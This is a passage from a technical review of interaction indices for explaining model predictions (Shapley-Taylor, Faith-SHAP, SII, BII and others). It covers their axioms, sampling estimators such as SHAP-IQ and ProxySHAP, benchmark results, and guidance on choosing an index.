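Faith-Banzhaf passes the baseline test without being efficient, so the test distinguishes between indices that the efficiency axiom groups together. SII and BII fail the test because they count every two-way interaction twice. They are therefore unsuitable for a reader who wants a pair's effect to appear only once, even in a model with no interactions among three or more features.

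Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the sharing rules for the Shapley value and Shapley-Taylor, and the rules for the others follow from their Möbius weights. They also work out the "recursive Shapley" method, which applies the Shapley value repeatedly and which Dhamdhere and colleagues had only sketched. At order ℓ, this is equivalent to drawing ℓ features from the interaction at random, with replacement, and crediting the group of distinct features drawn. At order 2, a pair's interaction gives 1/4 to each feature and 1/2 to the pair, so the method fails the baseline test. An augmented version passes the test by using the draws only for interactions of more than ℓ features.

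The totals below show what happens to one unit of interaction among 11 features at order 2.

| Rule | Single features, total | Pairs, total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recursive Shapley, either version | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Faith-SHAP | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| n-Shapley values | −4.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| SII | 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| BII | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, without its constant | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

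Only Shapley-Taylor and recursive Shapley divide the unit into nonnegative shares that sum to one. Recursive Shapley also shows that an efficient index can give single features part of a large interaction without making any share negative. The tradeoff is that its predictions on incomplete inputs are worse than those of Faith-SHAP, which by construction has the smallest weighted error of any efficient index.

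All these rules split an interaction equally among groups of the same size, because they treat each feature as either present or absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this too crude for continuous inputs. Their example is the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both inputs equal to 2 and a baseline of zero. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the output. Integrated Gradients, which is sensitive to the exponents, gives feature 1 100/101 of the output.

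Sum of Powers is an interaction method of the same type. At order 2, it assigns 3/8 of x₁²x₂x₃ to each pair that contains feature 1 and 1/4 to the remaining pair, whereas Shapley-Taylor would assign 1/3 to each pair. Changing the weights on contexts could not produce this result, because the exponents can't be recovered from the function's values with each feature present or absent.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, since different sets of reasonable axioms lead to different methods. They suggest a rule like Shapley-Taylor's, which gives large interactions only to the largest groups, for finding strong interactions of one particular size, and a recursive rule for bringing out interactions of every size up to ℓ.

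The advice about Shapley-Taylor fits its weights, which keep a pair's credit relatively close to the pair's own Möbius coefficient. But its usefulness depends on how well the baseline represents the absence of features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn warn that if no baseline does this, game-theoretic methods that rely on one may be unsuitable.

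## Estimating the indices from few model calls, 2023 to 2026

These indices are weighted sums over contexts, so calculating one exactly generally requires the model's output for all 2^n subsets of the n features. With 20 features, that means 1,048,576 model calls for one prediction, or almost three hours at 10 milliseconds per call. An estimator calls the model on only a sample of subsets and approximates the index from those outputs. Which estimators work depends on whether the index can be written as an average over arrival orders, as the solution of a regression, or as a sum of Möbius coefficients.

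Some index values can be computed exactly with few model calls. At order 2, the Shapley-Taylor credit of a single feature is v({i}) − v(∅), so 21 calls are enough for all 20 features. Analysts rarely know in advance that a model has no interactions among more than three features, but if they do, calls on the 1,351 subsets of up to three features are enough to compute every index.

The arithmetic after the model calls can also be a bottleneck. Kim and Lee's *TT-FSI* (2026) points out that the exact Faith-SHAP calculation in the shapiq package builds a table with 2^n rows and 2^n columns. For 20 features, the table would take up almost nine terabytes. The Möbius formula for Faith-SHAP depends only on the sizes of the two sets involved, so Kim and Lee process the features one at a time and track only those two sizes. Their program handles 20 features in under 10 seconds, but it still needs all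 2^n model outputs.

### Arrival orders and regression

SII and Shapley-Taylor are both averages over random arrival orders, so sampling orders is one way to estimate them. SII treats a pair as a single player, so an order is informative about the pair only if its members are adjacent. An order of 15 words has 14 adjacent pairs out of 105, and evaluating those 14 takes 30 model calls. Under Shapley-Taylor, every order is informative about all 105 pairs, but evaluating them takes about 120 calls.

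Faith-SHAP is the solution of a weighted regression, so one can estimate it by sampling subsets with probabilities proportional to the regression weights and fitting the polynomial to the model's outputs on them. Every model call then helps to estimate every credit.

Tsai and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 film reviews of 15 words and on a bank-marketing model with 17 features. They counted the model calls each approach needed to bring the average squared error of the pair credits below 0.001.

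| Index | Method | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-SHAP | Regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Arrival orders | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII | Arrival orders | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Each method estimated a different index, and Tsai and colleagues measured its error against the exact values of that index. An error of 0.001 is easier to reach for an index whose values are small. Their regression also used the l1 penalty of lasso, which helps when most pairs hardly interact, and the other two methods had no such penalty. The results are good evidence that penalized regression needs fewer model calls than drawing orders, but not that Faith-SHAP is inherently easier to estimate than SII.

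### Using every call for every group

The method in *SHAP-IQ* does without arrival orders. In the sum that defines the index of S, each subset T appears exactly once, in the joint effect whose context is the part of T outside S. Any cardinal index is therefore a single sum over subsets:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(s−k) × p(s, t − k) × (v(T) − v(∅)), summed over all subsets T,

where k is the number of features that S and T share. The multiplier depends on S but the output v(T) doesn't, so one model call can update the estimates for every group.

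For example, suppose there are four features and the sample includes the subset {1, 3}. The table shows what the model's output on {1, 3} is multiplied by for each of the six feature pairs.

| Index | Pair {1, 3} | Pair {2, 4} | Each of the other four pairs | Sum over all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-SHAP | 3/10 | 3/10 | −1/5 | −1/5 |
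| BII | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |

The estimator draws subsets at random, divides each term by the probability of drawing that subset, and averages the results. It evaluates the smallest and largest subsets in full because there are few of them. The estimates are correct on average and converge to the exact values as the sample grows. For SII and Shapley-Taylor, the multipliers sum to zero, so the pairs' total doesn't depend on which of the remaining subsets the estimator draws. Estimated Shapley-Taylor credits and n-Shapley values therefore still add up to the prediction, but estimated Faith-SHAP credits generally don't.

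On 14-word film reviews, *SHAP-IQ*'s method estimated SII and Shapley-Taylor more accurately than sampling random orders did. For Faith-SHAP, regression was more accurate on the reviews, but *SHAP-IQ*'s method was more accurate on synthetic games with 30 features. The method covered only the largest groups under Faith-SHAP, because there was no general formula for the context weights of smaller groups.

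The method multiplies whole outputs, but an interaction is often a small difference between large outputs. If the sample happens to contain too many subsets with positive multipliers, the outputs don't cancel properly and the estimate is noisy. *SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces this noise by averaging similar outputs before combining them. For each pair, it groups subsets into strata by which members of the pair are present and how many other features are present, and keeps one average per stratum. With 20 features, each pair has 4 × 19 = 76 strata. Each sampled subset belongs to exactly one of a pair's strata, so one call still updates every pair.

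Stratified sampling works especially well when the output depends mainly on how many features are present. In a majority game, all the outputs in a stratum are identical, so one sample from each stratum gives an exact answer. The index's weights are used only to combine the stratum averages, so the same averages can be used for SII, BII and Shapley-Taylor.

### Regression for SII and exact values for trees

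In 2023, Fumagalli and colleagues wrote in *SHAP-IQ* that SII and Shapley-Taylor were unlikely to have a regression form like Faith-SHAP's. By 2024, they had found a least-squares form for the pair values of SII and built KernelSHAP-IQ, an estimator that fits this form to sampled model outputs.

According to Thies and colleagues, KernelSHAP-IQ is accurate but needs many model calls and a lot of computation. Its regression has one unknown for every group of features, so 100 features give 5,050 unknowns at order 2 and 166,750 at order 3.

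For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP-IQ algorithm from *Beyond TreeSHAP* by Muschalik and colleagues computes SII exactly in polynomial time, without sampling. When a tree tests a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training cases. This determines the value function, so replacing missing features with a baseline requires a different algorithm.

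### Sparse Fourier representations

SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, code each feature as 1 or −1 depending on whether it is present, as in the polynomial fits with equal weights. When the game is written as a weighted sum of products of these values, the weights are its Fourier coefficients. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) cites several papers which found that a few Fourier terms often approximate a learned model well. SPEX searches for these terms, and ProxySPEX finds them with fewer model calls.

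Thies and colleagues describe ProxySPEX as a sequence of steps:

1. Sample subsets and call the model on each.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.
3. Extract the Fourier coefficients of the trees, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 95% of their total squared size.
4. Optionally, re-estimate the remaining coefficients by regression.
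5. Convert them into the chosen index.

The conversion depends on the weights of the index. Write f(C) for the Fourier coefficient of a group C of size c when present features are coded as 1 and absent ones as −1. (ProxySPEX uses the opposite signs, which only reverses the sign of the coefficients of odd-sized groups.) As in the polynomial fits, the BII of S is 2^s × f(S). SII also uses larger groups:

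SII(S) = 2^s × Σ f(C)/(c − s + 1), summed over all C that contain S and for which c − s is even.

The terms with odd c − s drop out because SII averages over all probabilities x from 0 to 1, where odd powers of 2x − 1 average to zero. In the four-feature AND game, every Fourier coefficient is 1/16, so a pair has an SII of 4 × (1/16 + 1/48) = 1/3.

Shapley values, where s = 1, therefore depend only on Fourier terms of odd size. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* describes a method based on this fact. The method fits boosted trees, picks out their largest odd-sized terms, and uses regression to estimate these together with the single-feature terms. It returns Shapley values but no interactions.

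A decision tree of depth d can have on the order of 4^d Fourier coefficients, so ProxySPEX has to discard many of them to keep the later steps manageable, which limits its accuracy. When Thies and colleagues raised the threshold from 95% to 99.9% on an insurance dataset with 85 features, ProxySPEX still discarded more than 48% of the coefficients, and its estimates improved little.

### ProxySHAP

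In May 2026, Thies and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees to sampled outputs but avoids the Fourier step. The trees take n yes-or-no variables that show which features are present, and they are trained to predict the model's output with only those features present. The fitted trees act as a proxy, a simpler game that approximates the original.

A leaf of a tree contributes its value only if certain features are present and certain others are absent. If a leaf is worth 6 when features 1 and 2 are present and feature 3 is absent, the resulting game has two non-zero Möbius coefficients, 6 for {1, 2} and −6 for {1, 2, 3}. Applying the Möbius weights gives the pair {1, 2} an SII of 6 − 6/2 = 3 and an order-2 Shapley-Taylor index of 6 − 6/3 = 4. The pair {1, 3} has an SII of −3 and a Shapley-Taylor index of −2.

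The index of the whole proxy is the sum of the contributions of all its leaves. Thies and colleagues derive a formula for a leaf's contribution, so they don't need to list the leaf's Möbius coefficients. Computing the index for one group takes time proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. Features that never appear together on a path from root to leaf have no interaction in the proxy, so the program can skip most groups when there are many features.

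On nine datasets, this extraction was between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as the Fourier route, except for triples in trees of depth 3, where the Fourier route was sometimes slightly faster. This speed matters less when the model is slow, because the model calls then take most of the time.

Errors in the proxy carry over to its interactions. ProxySHAP can correct for this by calculating the residual, v(T) minus the proxy's output, for each sampled subset. It estimates the residual's interactions with *SHAP-IQ*'s weighted sum and adds them to the proxy's interactions. This is valid because the indices are linear. If the sample contains all 2^n subsets, the corrected result is exact.

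### When the correction helps

The correction removes bias but adds noise. Thies and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of the weighted sum for SII when all subset sizes are equally likely. The bound is proportional to n^(s−1) divided by the number of sampled subsets for groups of two or more features, and to log n divided by that number for single features. It also grows with the square of the largest value in the game, so the correction is less noisy when the proxy fits well and leaves small residuals.

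A pair among 30 features shows where this growth comes from. The value of the pair by itself enters its SII through the empty context, with weight 1/29, but the estimator has only a 1 in 13,485 chance of drawing exactly that pair. When it draws the pair, it has to multiply the value by 13,485/29 = 465 to make up for the draws that missed it. For a triple, the factor is about 4,500.

The bound assumes independent samples, but ProxySHAP uses the same subsets to fit the proxy and to correct it. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to this procedure. They tried using separate subsets for the two steps, but the estimates were worse.

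They tested the correction on 32 tabular datasets. For pairs under SII, it reduced the error in games with up to 90 features, given enough calls. For triples, it increased the error in games with more than 30 features, even with many calls. They recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is much larger than n^(ℓ−1), where ℓ is the maximum order.

The second part of this advice is hard to apply because n^(ℓ−1) shows how the required number of calls grows, but not how large it is. For pairs among 60 features, it is only 60, but in medium-sized games the correction began to help only above 10,000 calls. The bound for BII grows more slowly, with the square root of n, yet at 35,000 calls the correction stopped helping BII pairs at about 35 features. Testing the correction on a similar game with known interactions is probably a better guide than either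 bound.

### The benchmark of 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ and older estimators on 54 tabular, image, text and molecular datasets with 12 to 1,776 features. They explained 30 predictions per dataset and measured error as the squared error of the estimates divided by the total squared size of the true interactions. ProxySPEX had previously been the best method with few model calls, and KernelSHAP-IQ with many. ProxySHAP generally had a lower error than both, often by orders of magnitude.

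The abstract's claim that this method has the lowest error with both small and large numbers of calls is slightly too strong. In the appendix, KernelSHAP-IQ can still do better for SII pairs with about 30 features and many calls, for example on datasets about soybean diseases, radar signals and student dropout. A linear proxy, a regression with terms for the groups of interest, also beats the boosted trees on some datasets.

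The comparison with ProxySPEX may also understate how well that method does in normal use. Its standard implementation tunes the boosted trees first, but Thies and colleagues gave both methods the same trees with default settings, which is a fair way to compare how they extract interactions. When ProxySPEX kept nearly all of its Fourier coefficients, its estimates became much closer to ProxySHAP's, so most of the gap seems to come from the discarded coefficients.

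By default, the proxy uses 100 trees with a depth of up to 6. For datasets with more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees with a depth of up to 3 gave lower errors than the default at every number of model calls tested.

A more serious concern is that many of the models being explained are boosted trees, which a proxy made of boosted trees should imitate easily. Thies and colleagues raise this concern and answer that ProxySHAP keeps its advantage on other kinds of models, including image and language networks, graph networks, synthetic games, and TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data.

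This answer is convincing for small games, but less so for large ones. In the paper's list of datasets, 24 of the 54 models are boosted trees, including every model with more than 35 features. The only larger games with other kinds of models are outside the 54: two synthetic games with 70 and 90 features, and an image-text model with 60 to 72. The evidence that ProxySHAP scales to thousands of features therefore comes entirely from boosted trees, and the claim needs a test on a large neural network.

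### Which indices the software supports

The shapiq package includes all the estimators in the table except ProxySHAP, whose code Thies and colleagues released separately and built on shapiq.

| Estimator | What it uses | Indices |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Arrival orders | SII, with a separate method for Shapley-Taylor |
| SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ | Context weights | Any cardinal index whose context weights are known |
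| KernelSHAP-IQ | Regression | SII and BII |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | The structure of the model's trees | SII and n-Shapley values |
| ProxySPEX | Fourier coefficients of a proxy | Any index with Möbius weights |
| ProxySHAP | Leaves of a proxy and Möbius weights | SII, n-Shapley values, BII, Faith-Banzhaf, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-SHAP and the chaining index |

With ProxySHAP, an analyst who has already fitted the trees can switch from one index to another without calling the model again. In 2022, Faith-SHAP took 887 calls against 3,960 for SII, which was a practical reason to choose it then but is no longer a good one.

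## Which index is used in practice, and for what reasons

Almost any of the indices can now be calculated from the same model calls, so analysts have to choose between them on grounds other than the amount of computation. Two applied papers explain their choice in detail, and both favour Banzhaf-type weights. One uses them to keep credits consistent when features are merged or split, and the other to avoid inputs that its model can't interpret.

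### The case for BII

Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, proposed BII for explaining individual predictions and derived it from a shorter list of axioms. They keep symmetry, generalized 2-efficiency and the limit condition from Grabisch and Roubens, but replace linearity and dummy with a monotonicity axiom. It compares the same group in two games:

- If the group's joint effect is at least as large in the first game in every context, and larger in at least one, its credit must be larger in the first game.
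- If the joint effects are equal in every context, the credits must be equal.

This condition requires a positive weight for every context, so it is stricter than the monotonicity of Fujimoto and colleagues, which excludes negative weights but allows zeros. SII and BII meet it, but Shapley-Taylor fails for groups smaller than the maximum order, because it uses only their empty context. In an example from Patel and colleagues, a model multiplies three features and a constant c. At order 3, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair zero, however large c is. (They print c as the pair's BII, but the average over its two contexts is c/2.) Faith-SHAP and n-Shapley values, which came later, also fail for smaller groups, because some of their weights are negative.

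One argument for generalized 2-efficiency comes from how text is split into tokens. One parser may treat "isn't" as a single token, while another may split it into "is" and "n't". Under the Banzhaf interaction index (BII), the credits of the two pieces add up to the credit of the whole word if the model's outputs are the same either way.

To show what happens without this axiom, Patel and colleagues used census data that record education twice, as a label and as a number. They trained a random forest and computed the SII between marital status and each version of education. For one person, the two values were −0.068 and 0.050, which sum to −0.018, but the SII was −0.077 after the two education features were merged. In all five cases they list for marital status, the merged value had the same sign as the sum but was between 1.7 and 4.3 times as large. These selected cases show how inconsistent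 SII can be under merging, but they aren't evidence that BII describes the forest better, because BII passes any such test by construction.

A second experiment used a small decision tree that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Changing one leaf from 0.67 to 0.01 raised the joint effect of marital status and capital gain from 0.33 to 0.99 in one context. BII and SII both rose, and only Set-QII, a measure that resets a whole group of features at once, stayed the same. The experiment supports monotonicity but gives no reason to choose BII over SII.

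### Giving up efficiency over groups

Patel and colleagues' limit condition sets the credit of the full set equal to its discrete derivative. They don't require the credits to add up to the prediction. The condition fixes only one credit, so their description of it is too broad. They say it makes the total influence equal to the rate at which the features change the output, much as a gradient does. In the four-feature AND game, the BII credits of all groups sum to 5, while the derivative of the full set is 1.

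A better reason for giving up efficiency is that it conflicts with two other axioms, the limit condition and monotonicity. In the two-feature AND game, the limit condition gives the pair the entire output of 1, so efficiency leaves a total of 0 for the single features. But each feature adds 1 when the other is present, so monotonicity requires each feature to get more than it would in a game that is always worth 0. No index can satisfy all three requirements. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP violate monotonicity, BII violates efficiency, and recursive Shapley at order 2 violates the limit condition.

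*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for single-feature credit. It treats efficiency as the critical axiom because efficiency ties the credits to the quantity the analyst wants to explain. It argues that the other axioms govern only how a method summarizes the values of v, and that the choice of v matters more. The disagreement stems from whether the credits are meant to divide up a prediction or to measure interaction.

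### FIxLIP and the choice of presence probability

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIxLIP, a method for explaining models such as CLIP. These models convert an image and a caption into vectors and score how similar the two are. The features are image patches and text tokens, and v is the similarity score after masking some patches and tokens. FIxLIP applies the weighted Banzhaf fit of degree 2 to these scores, with presence probability p.

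Baniecki and colleagues give two reasons for preferring these weights to Shapley weights. The first is that p controls how complete the masked inputs are. An image becomes unrecognizable when most of its patches are hidden, and a caption becomes ambiguous when few words are left. A p above 0.5 gives more weight to inputs closer to those the model normally sees. In their method, the analyst chooses p, and the same value applies to image and text.

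The value of p nearly fixes the share of the input that remains visible. With 196 patches and 30 text tokens, p = 0.5 leaves between 40% and 60% of the tokens visible in almost every mask. The Faith-SHAP regression gives far more weight to nearly complete inputs, but it gives just as much to nearly empty ones, which Baniecki and colleagues want to avoid.

The second reason is computational. CLIP processes images and text separately, so 2,000 encoder runs on 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions provide a million similarity scores. These scores are not independent, because they reuse the same images and captions, but Baniecki and colleagues prove that the million scores estimate the fitting error at least as precisely as 500 independent scores would. The researchers report that this sampling makes estimation 5 to 20 times as efficient as traditional Shapley interaction methods.

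The trick requires the probability of a mask to be the product of an image part and a text part. Baniecki and colleagues say it is unknown whether Shapley weights can be split this way, but the Faith-SHAP regression weights cannot. Weights that depend only on the number of tokens present can be split only if each additional token multiplies the weight by the same factor. The weighted Banzhaf fit meets this condition. With four features, the Faith-SHAP weights for sets of one, two and three are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, so they halve and then double.

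The merging property that Patel and colleagues valued holds only at p = 0.5, which matters for text. In an AND game of two tokens with p = 0.7, each token has a weighted Banzhaf value of 0.7, for a total of 1.4, but the merged token has a value of 1. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a biomedical image-text model, using a standard tokenizer's subword pieces as the text features. If p is not 0.5, the way the tokenizer splits a long medical term could affect the term's total credit.

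### Results on image and text

An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 text tokens give 226 tokens in total, which form 25,425 pairs. By default, FIxLIP keeps only the tokens with the largest individual credits. Keeping the top 72, for example, leaves 2,556 pairs. This shortcut can miss an exclusive OR, and so can the similar shortlist in the Shapley-Taylor paper.

Baniecki and colleagues evaluated the explanations on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and on the labelled images of ImageNet-1k. They extended two existing tests from single credits to pairs:

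- The pointing game checks whether the credit falls on the relevant part of the image.
- The insertion and deletion test adds or removes tokens in the order suggested by the explanation and measures the area between the two resulting curves of similarity scores.

Explanations that included credits for token pairs outperformed explanations with only single-token credits. This finding is good evidence for including pairs, but it doesn't by itself favour Banzhaf weights over Shapley weights.

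In 2026, Thies and colleagues repeated the experiment with their ProxySHAP estimator on 200 image-caption pairs from MS COCO, each with about 60 to 72 features after filtering. They estimated the faithful Banzhaf index of order 2 for two versions of CLIP, using between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. Without its residual correction, ProxySHAP gave better insertion and deletion scores for the computation used than either FIxLIP's original regression or ProxySPEX. The correction made the calculation take about ten times as long and didn't improve the result.

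Part of the gain probably arises because the regression has to estimate 2,629 coefficients for 72 features, and 1,000 calls don't provide enough data to determine them all. Thies and colleagues also counted each image-caption pair as a full call to both encoders, which ignores the computation saved by FIxLIP's cross-modal sampling, although they examined that sampling separately. Since all three methods estimated the same type of index, the re-run compares estimators and provides little evidence about which index to use.

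### Language models

For language models, the number of features has often determined which index is used. *ProxySPEX* (2025) puts the practical limit of the SHAP-IQ approach at about 20 features and that of SPEX at about 1,000. SPEX and ProxySPEX both search for large Fourier coefficients, so they don't start from an interaction index. But among feature groups of the same size, those with the largest Banzhaf interaction index also have the largest coefficients.

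*SPEX* (2025) compares methods by how faithfully they reproduce the model's outputs on masked inputs. Banzhaf values and LIME, which fits a sparse linear model, were the best methods that credit only single features, but SPEX significantly outperformed both. SPEX was about as faithful as Faith-Banzhaf at the highest feasible order for each input length, but Faith-Banzhaf required too much computation for long inputs. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a 20% improvement over single-feature methods and notes that similar faithfulness is possible with a tenth of the model calls.

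If the fit is computed exactly, adding pair terms to a best-fitting polynomial can never increase its error. The comparison is therefore useful mainly for showing how large the gain is and whether it remains when the fit is estimated from a limited number of calls.

### How faithfulness tests favour particular indices

Baniecki and colleagues define *p*-faithfulness as the squared error of an explanation, averaged over masks in which each token is present with probability p. FIxLIP minimizes this error, so if it is computed exactly, no other explanation of order 2 can have a lower error on a test with the same p.

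The four-feature AND game shows how much the weighting of the test matters. The table gives R² for the order-2 explanations, where 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse. In each column, features are kept independently with the probability shown.

| Explanation | R² with probability 0.5 | R² with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Banzhaf | 0.67 | 0.67 |
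| Faith-SHAP | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| n-Shapley values | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Weighted Banzhaf fit with p = 0.9 | −4.37 | 0.99 |

Faith-Banzhaf scores best in the first test by construction but does no better than Shapley-Taylor in the second. The weighted Banzhaf fit goes from last to first. The choice of test inputs could therefore make any of several indices look best. The good results for Banzhaf values in *SPEX* are what one would expect if the test kept each feature with probability one half, since Banzhaf values give the best linear fit under those weights. A fair comparison should use test weights that reflect how people will use the explanation, for example by estimating how much of the input is likely to be missing.

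Insertion and deletion scores don't directly reward the fit of a polynomial, but they depend only on the order in which the explanation adds or removes features, so doubling every credit leaves them unchanged. In the AND game, all features are interchangeable, so every explanation in the table gets the same score, however different its credits are.

The scores also depend on how the test removes features. FIxLIP masks text through the model's attention mechanism, and replacing words with neutral ones instead could produce different curves. An insertion curve must also begin with nearly empty inputs, even though Baniecki and colleagues introduced p partly to reduce the influence of such inputs.

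### Comparisons with human judgments

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* discusses a check that doesn't rely on masked outputs. It uses HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents, in which human annotators have marked the supporting facts. The check is to measure how much these facts overlap with the words in SPEX's interactions. The paper questions how well this works, because the annotations are a flat set of words, while SPEX returns combinations. Two indices could pair the same words differently and still have the same overlap.

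Baniecki and colleagues also cite user studies by Liang and colleagues, which found that people need to see pairwise interactions to understand complex models that combine several types of input. As Baniecki and colleagues describe them, these studies support showing pairwise interactions but do not establish which index to use. The survey by Lundberg and colleagues about fever and cough concerned only single features.

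Patel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was little evidence that mathematically justified explanations help people understand a model's decisions, and they cited work suggesting that explanations can make software developers overconfident. A user study of the indices would have to show people the same prediction with the different credits the indices assign, then test whether they can predict what the model does when the input changes. Asking which explanation they prefer would not be enough, because a simple explanation can be appealing but wrong.

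### Causal values and the 2026 guide

In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) change the value function instead of the weights. They start from a causal graph of which variables influence which others. The value of a set T is the expected outcome after setting the features in T to their observed values and letting the other variables respond.

Suppose education affects a loan decision only through income. Setting education alone raises the chance of approval by 10 percentage points, and setting income alone raises it by 30. Once income is set, education has no further effect, so setting both also raises it by 30. Their interaction is 30 − 10 − 30 = −10, and SII, BII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP all give the pair this value at order 2. The interaction comes from the causal graph and would exist even if the final decision depended on income alone.

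The same structure saves computation, because any two sets that differ only by variables whose influence is blocked, such as income alone and income with education, have the same value. Witter and colleagues find all the distinct values first and apply the weights afterwards, so the method also works for SII, n-Shapley values and Banzhaf-type weights. They focus on the Shapley value because of its "widespread adoption", which makes the choice convenient for readers but is not evidence that its weights suit causal questions. The results also depend on having the right graph, and their experiments used graphs learned from data.

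Naudot and colleagues conclude in their guide to power indices that no single index is best. They advise analysts to decide what counts as a player and what v should measure before choosing an index. A group of features that is meaningful only as a unit can be treated as one player, but its credit then measures the group's total contribution, not the interaction among its members.

The next step is to decide which properties matter. For example, someone who plans to act on individual features may need each feature's credit to have the same sign as the effect of removing it from the complete input. Among the indices in the guide, only the leave-one-out index guarantees this, because Shapley and Banzhaf values also average over incomplete inputs. For pairs, the closest equivalent is the external interaction index, which uses the pair's joint effect when all other features are present.

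Naudot and colleagues also recommend checking what would change under a different index, and taking any change in the top-ranked feature seriously. The same check is useful for pairs of features, whose ranking can also depend on the index, as in the fraud model with the eleven-condition rule.
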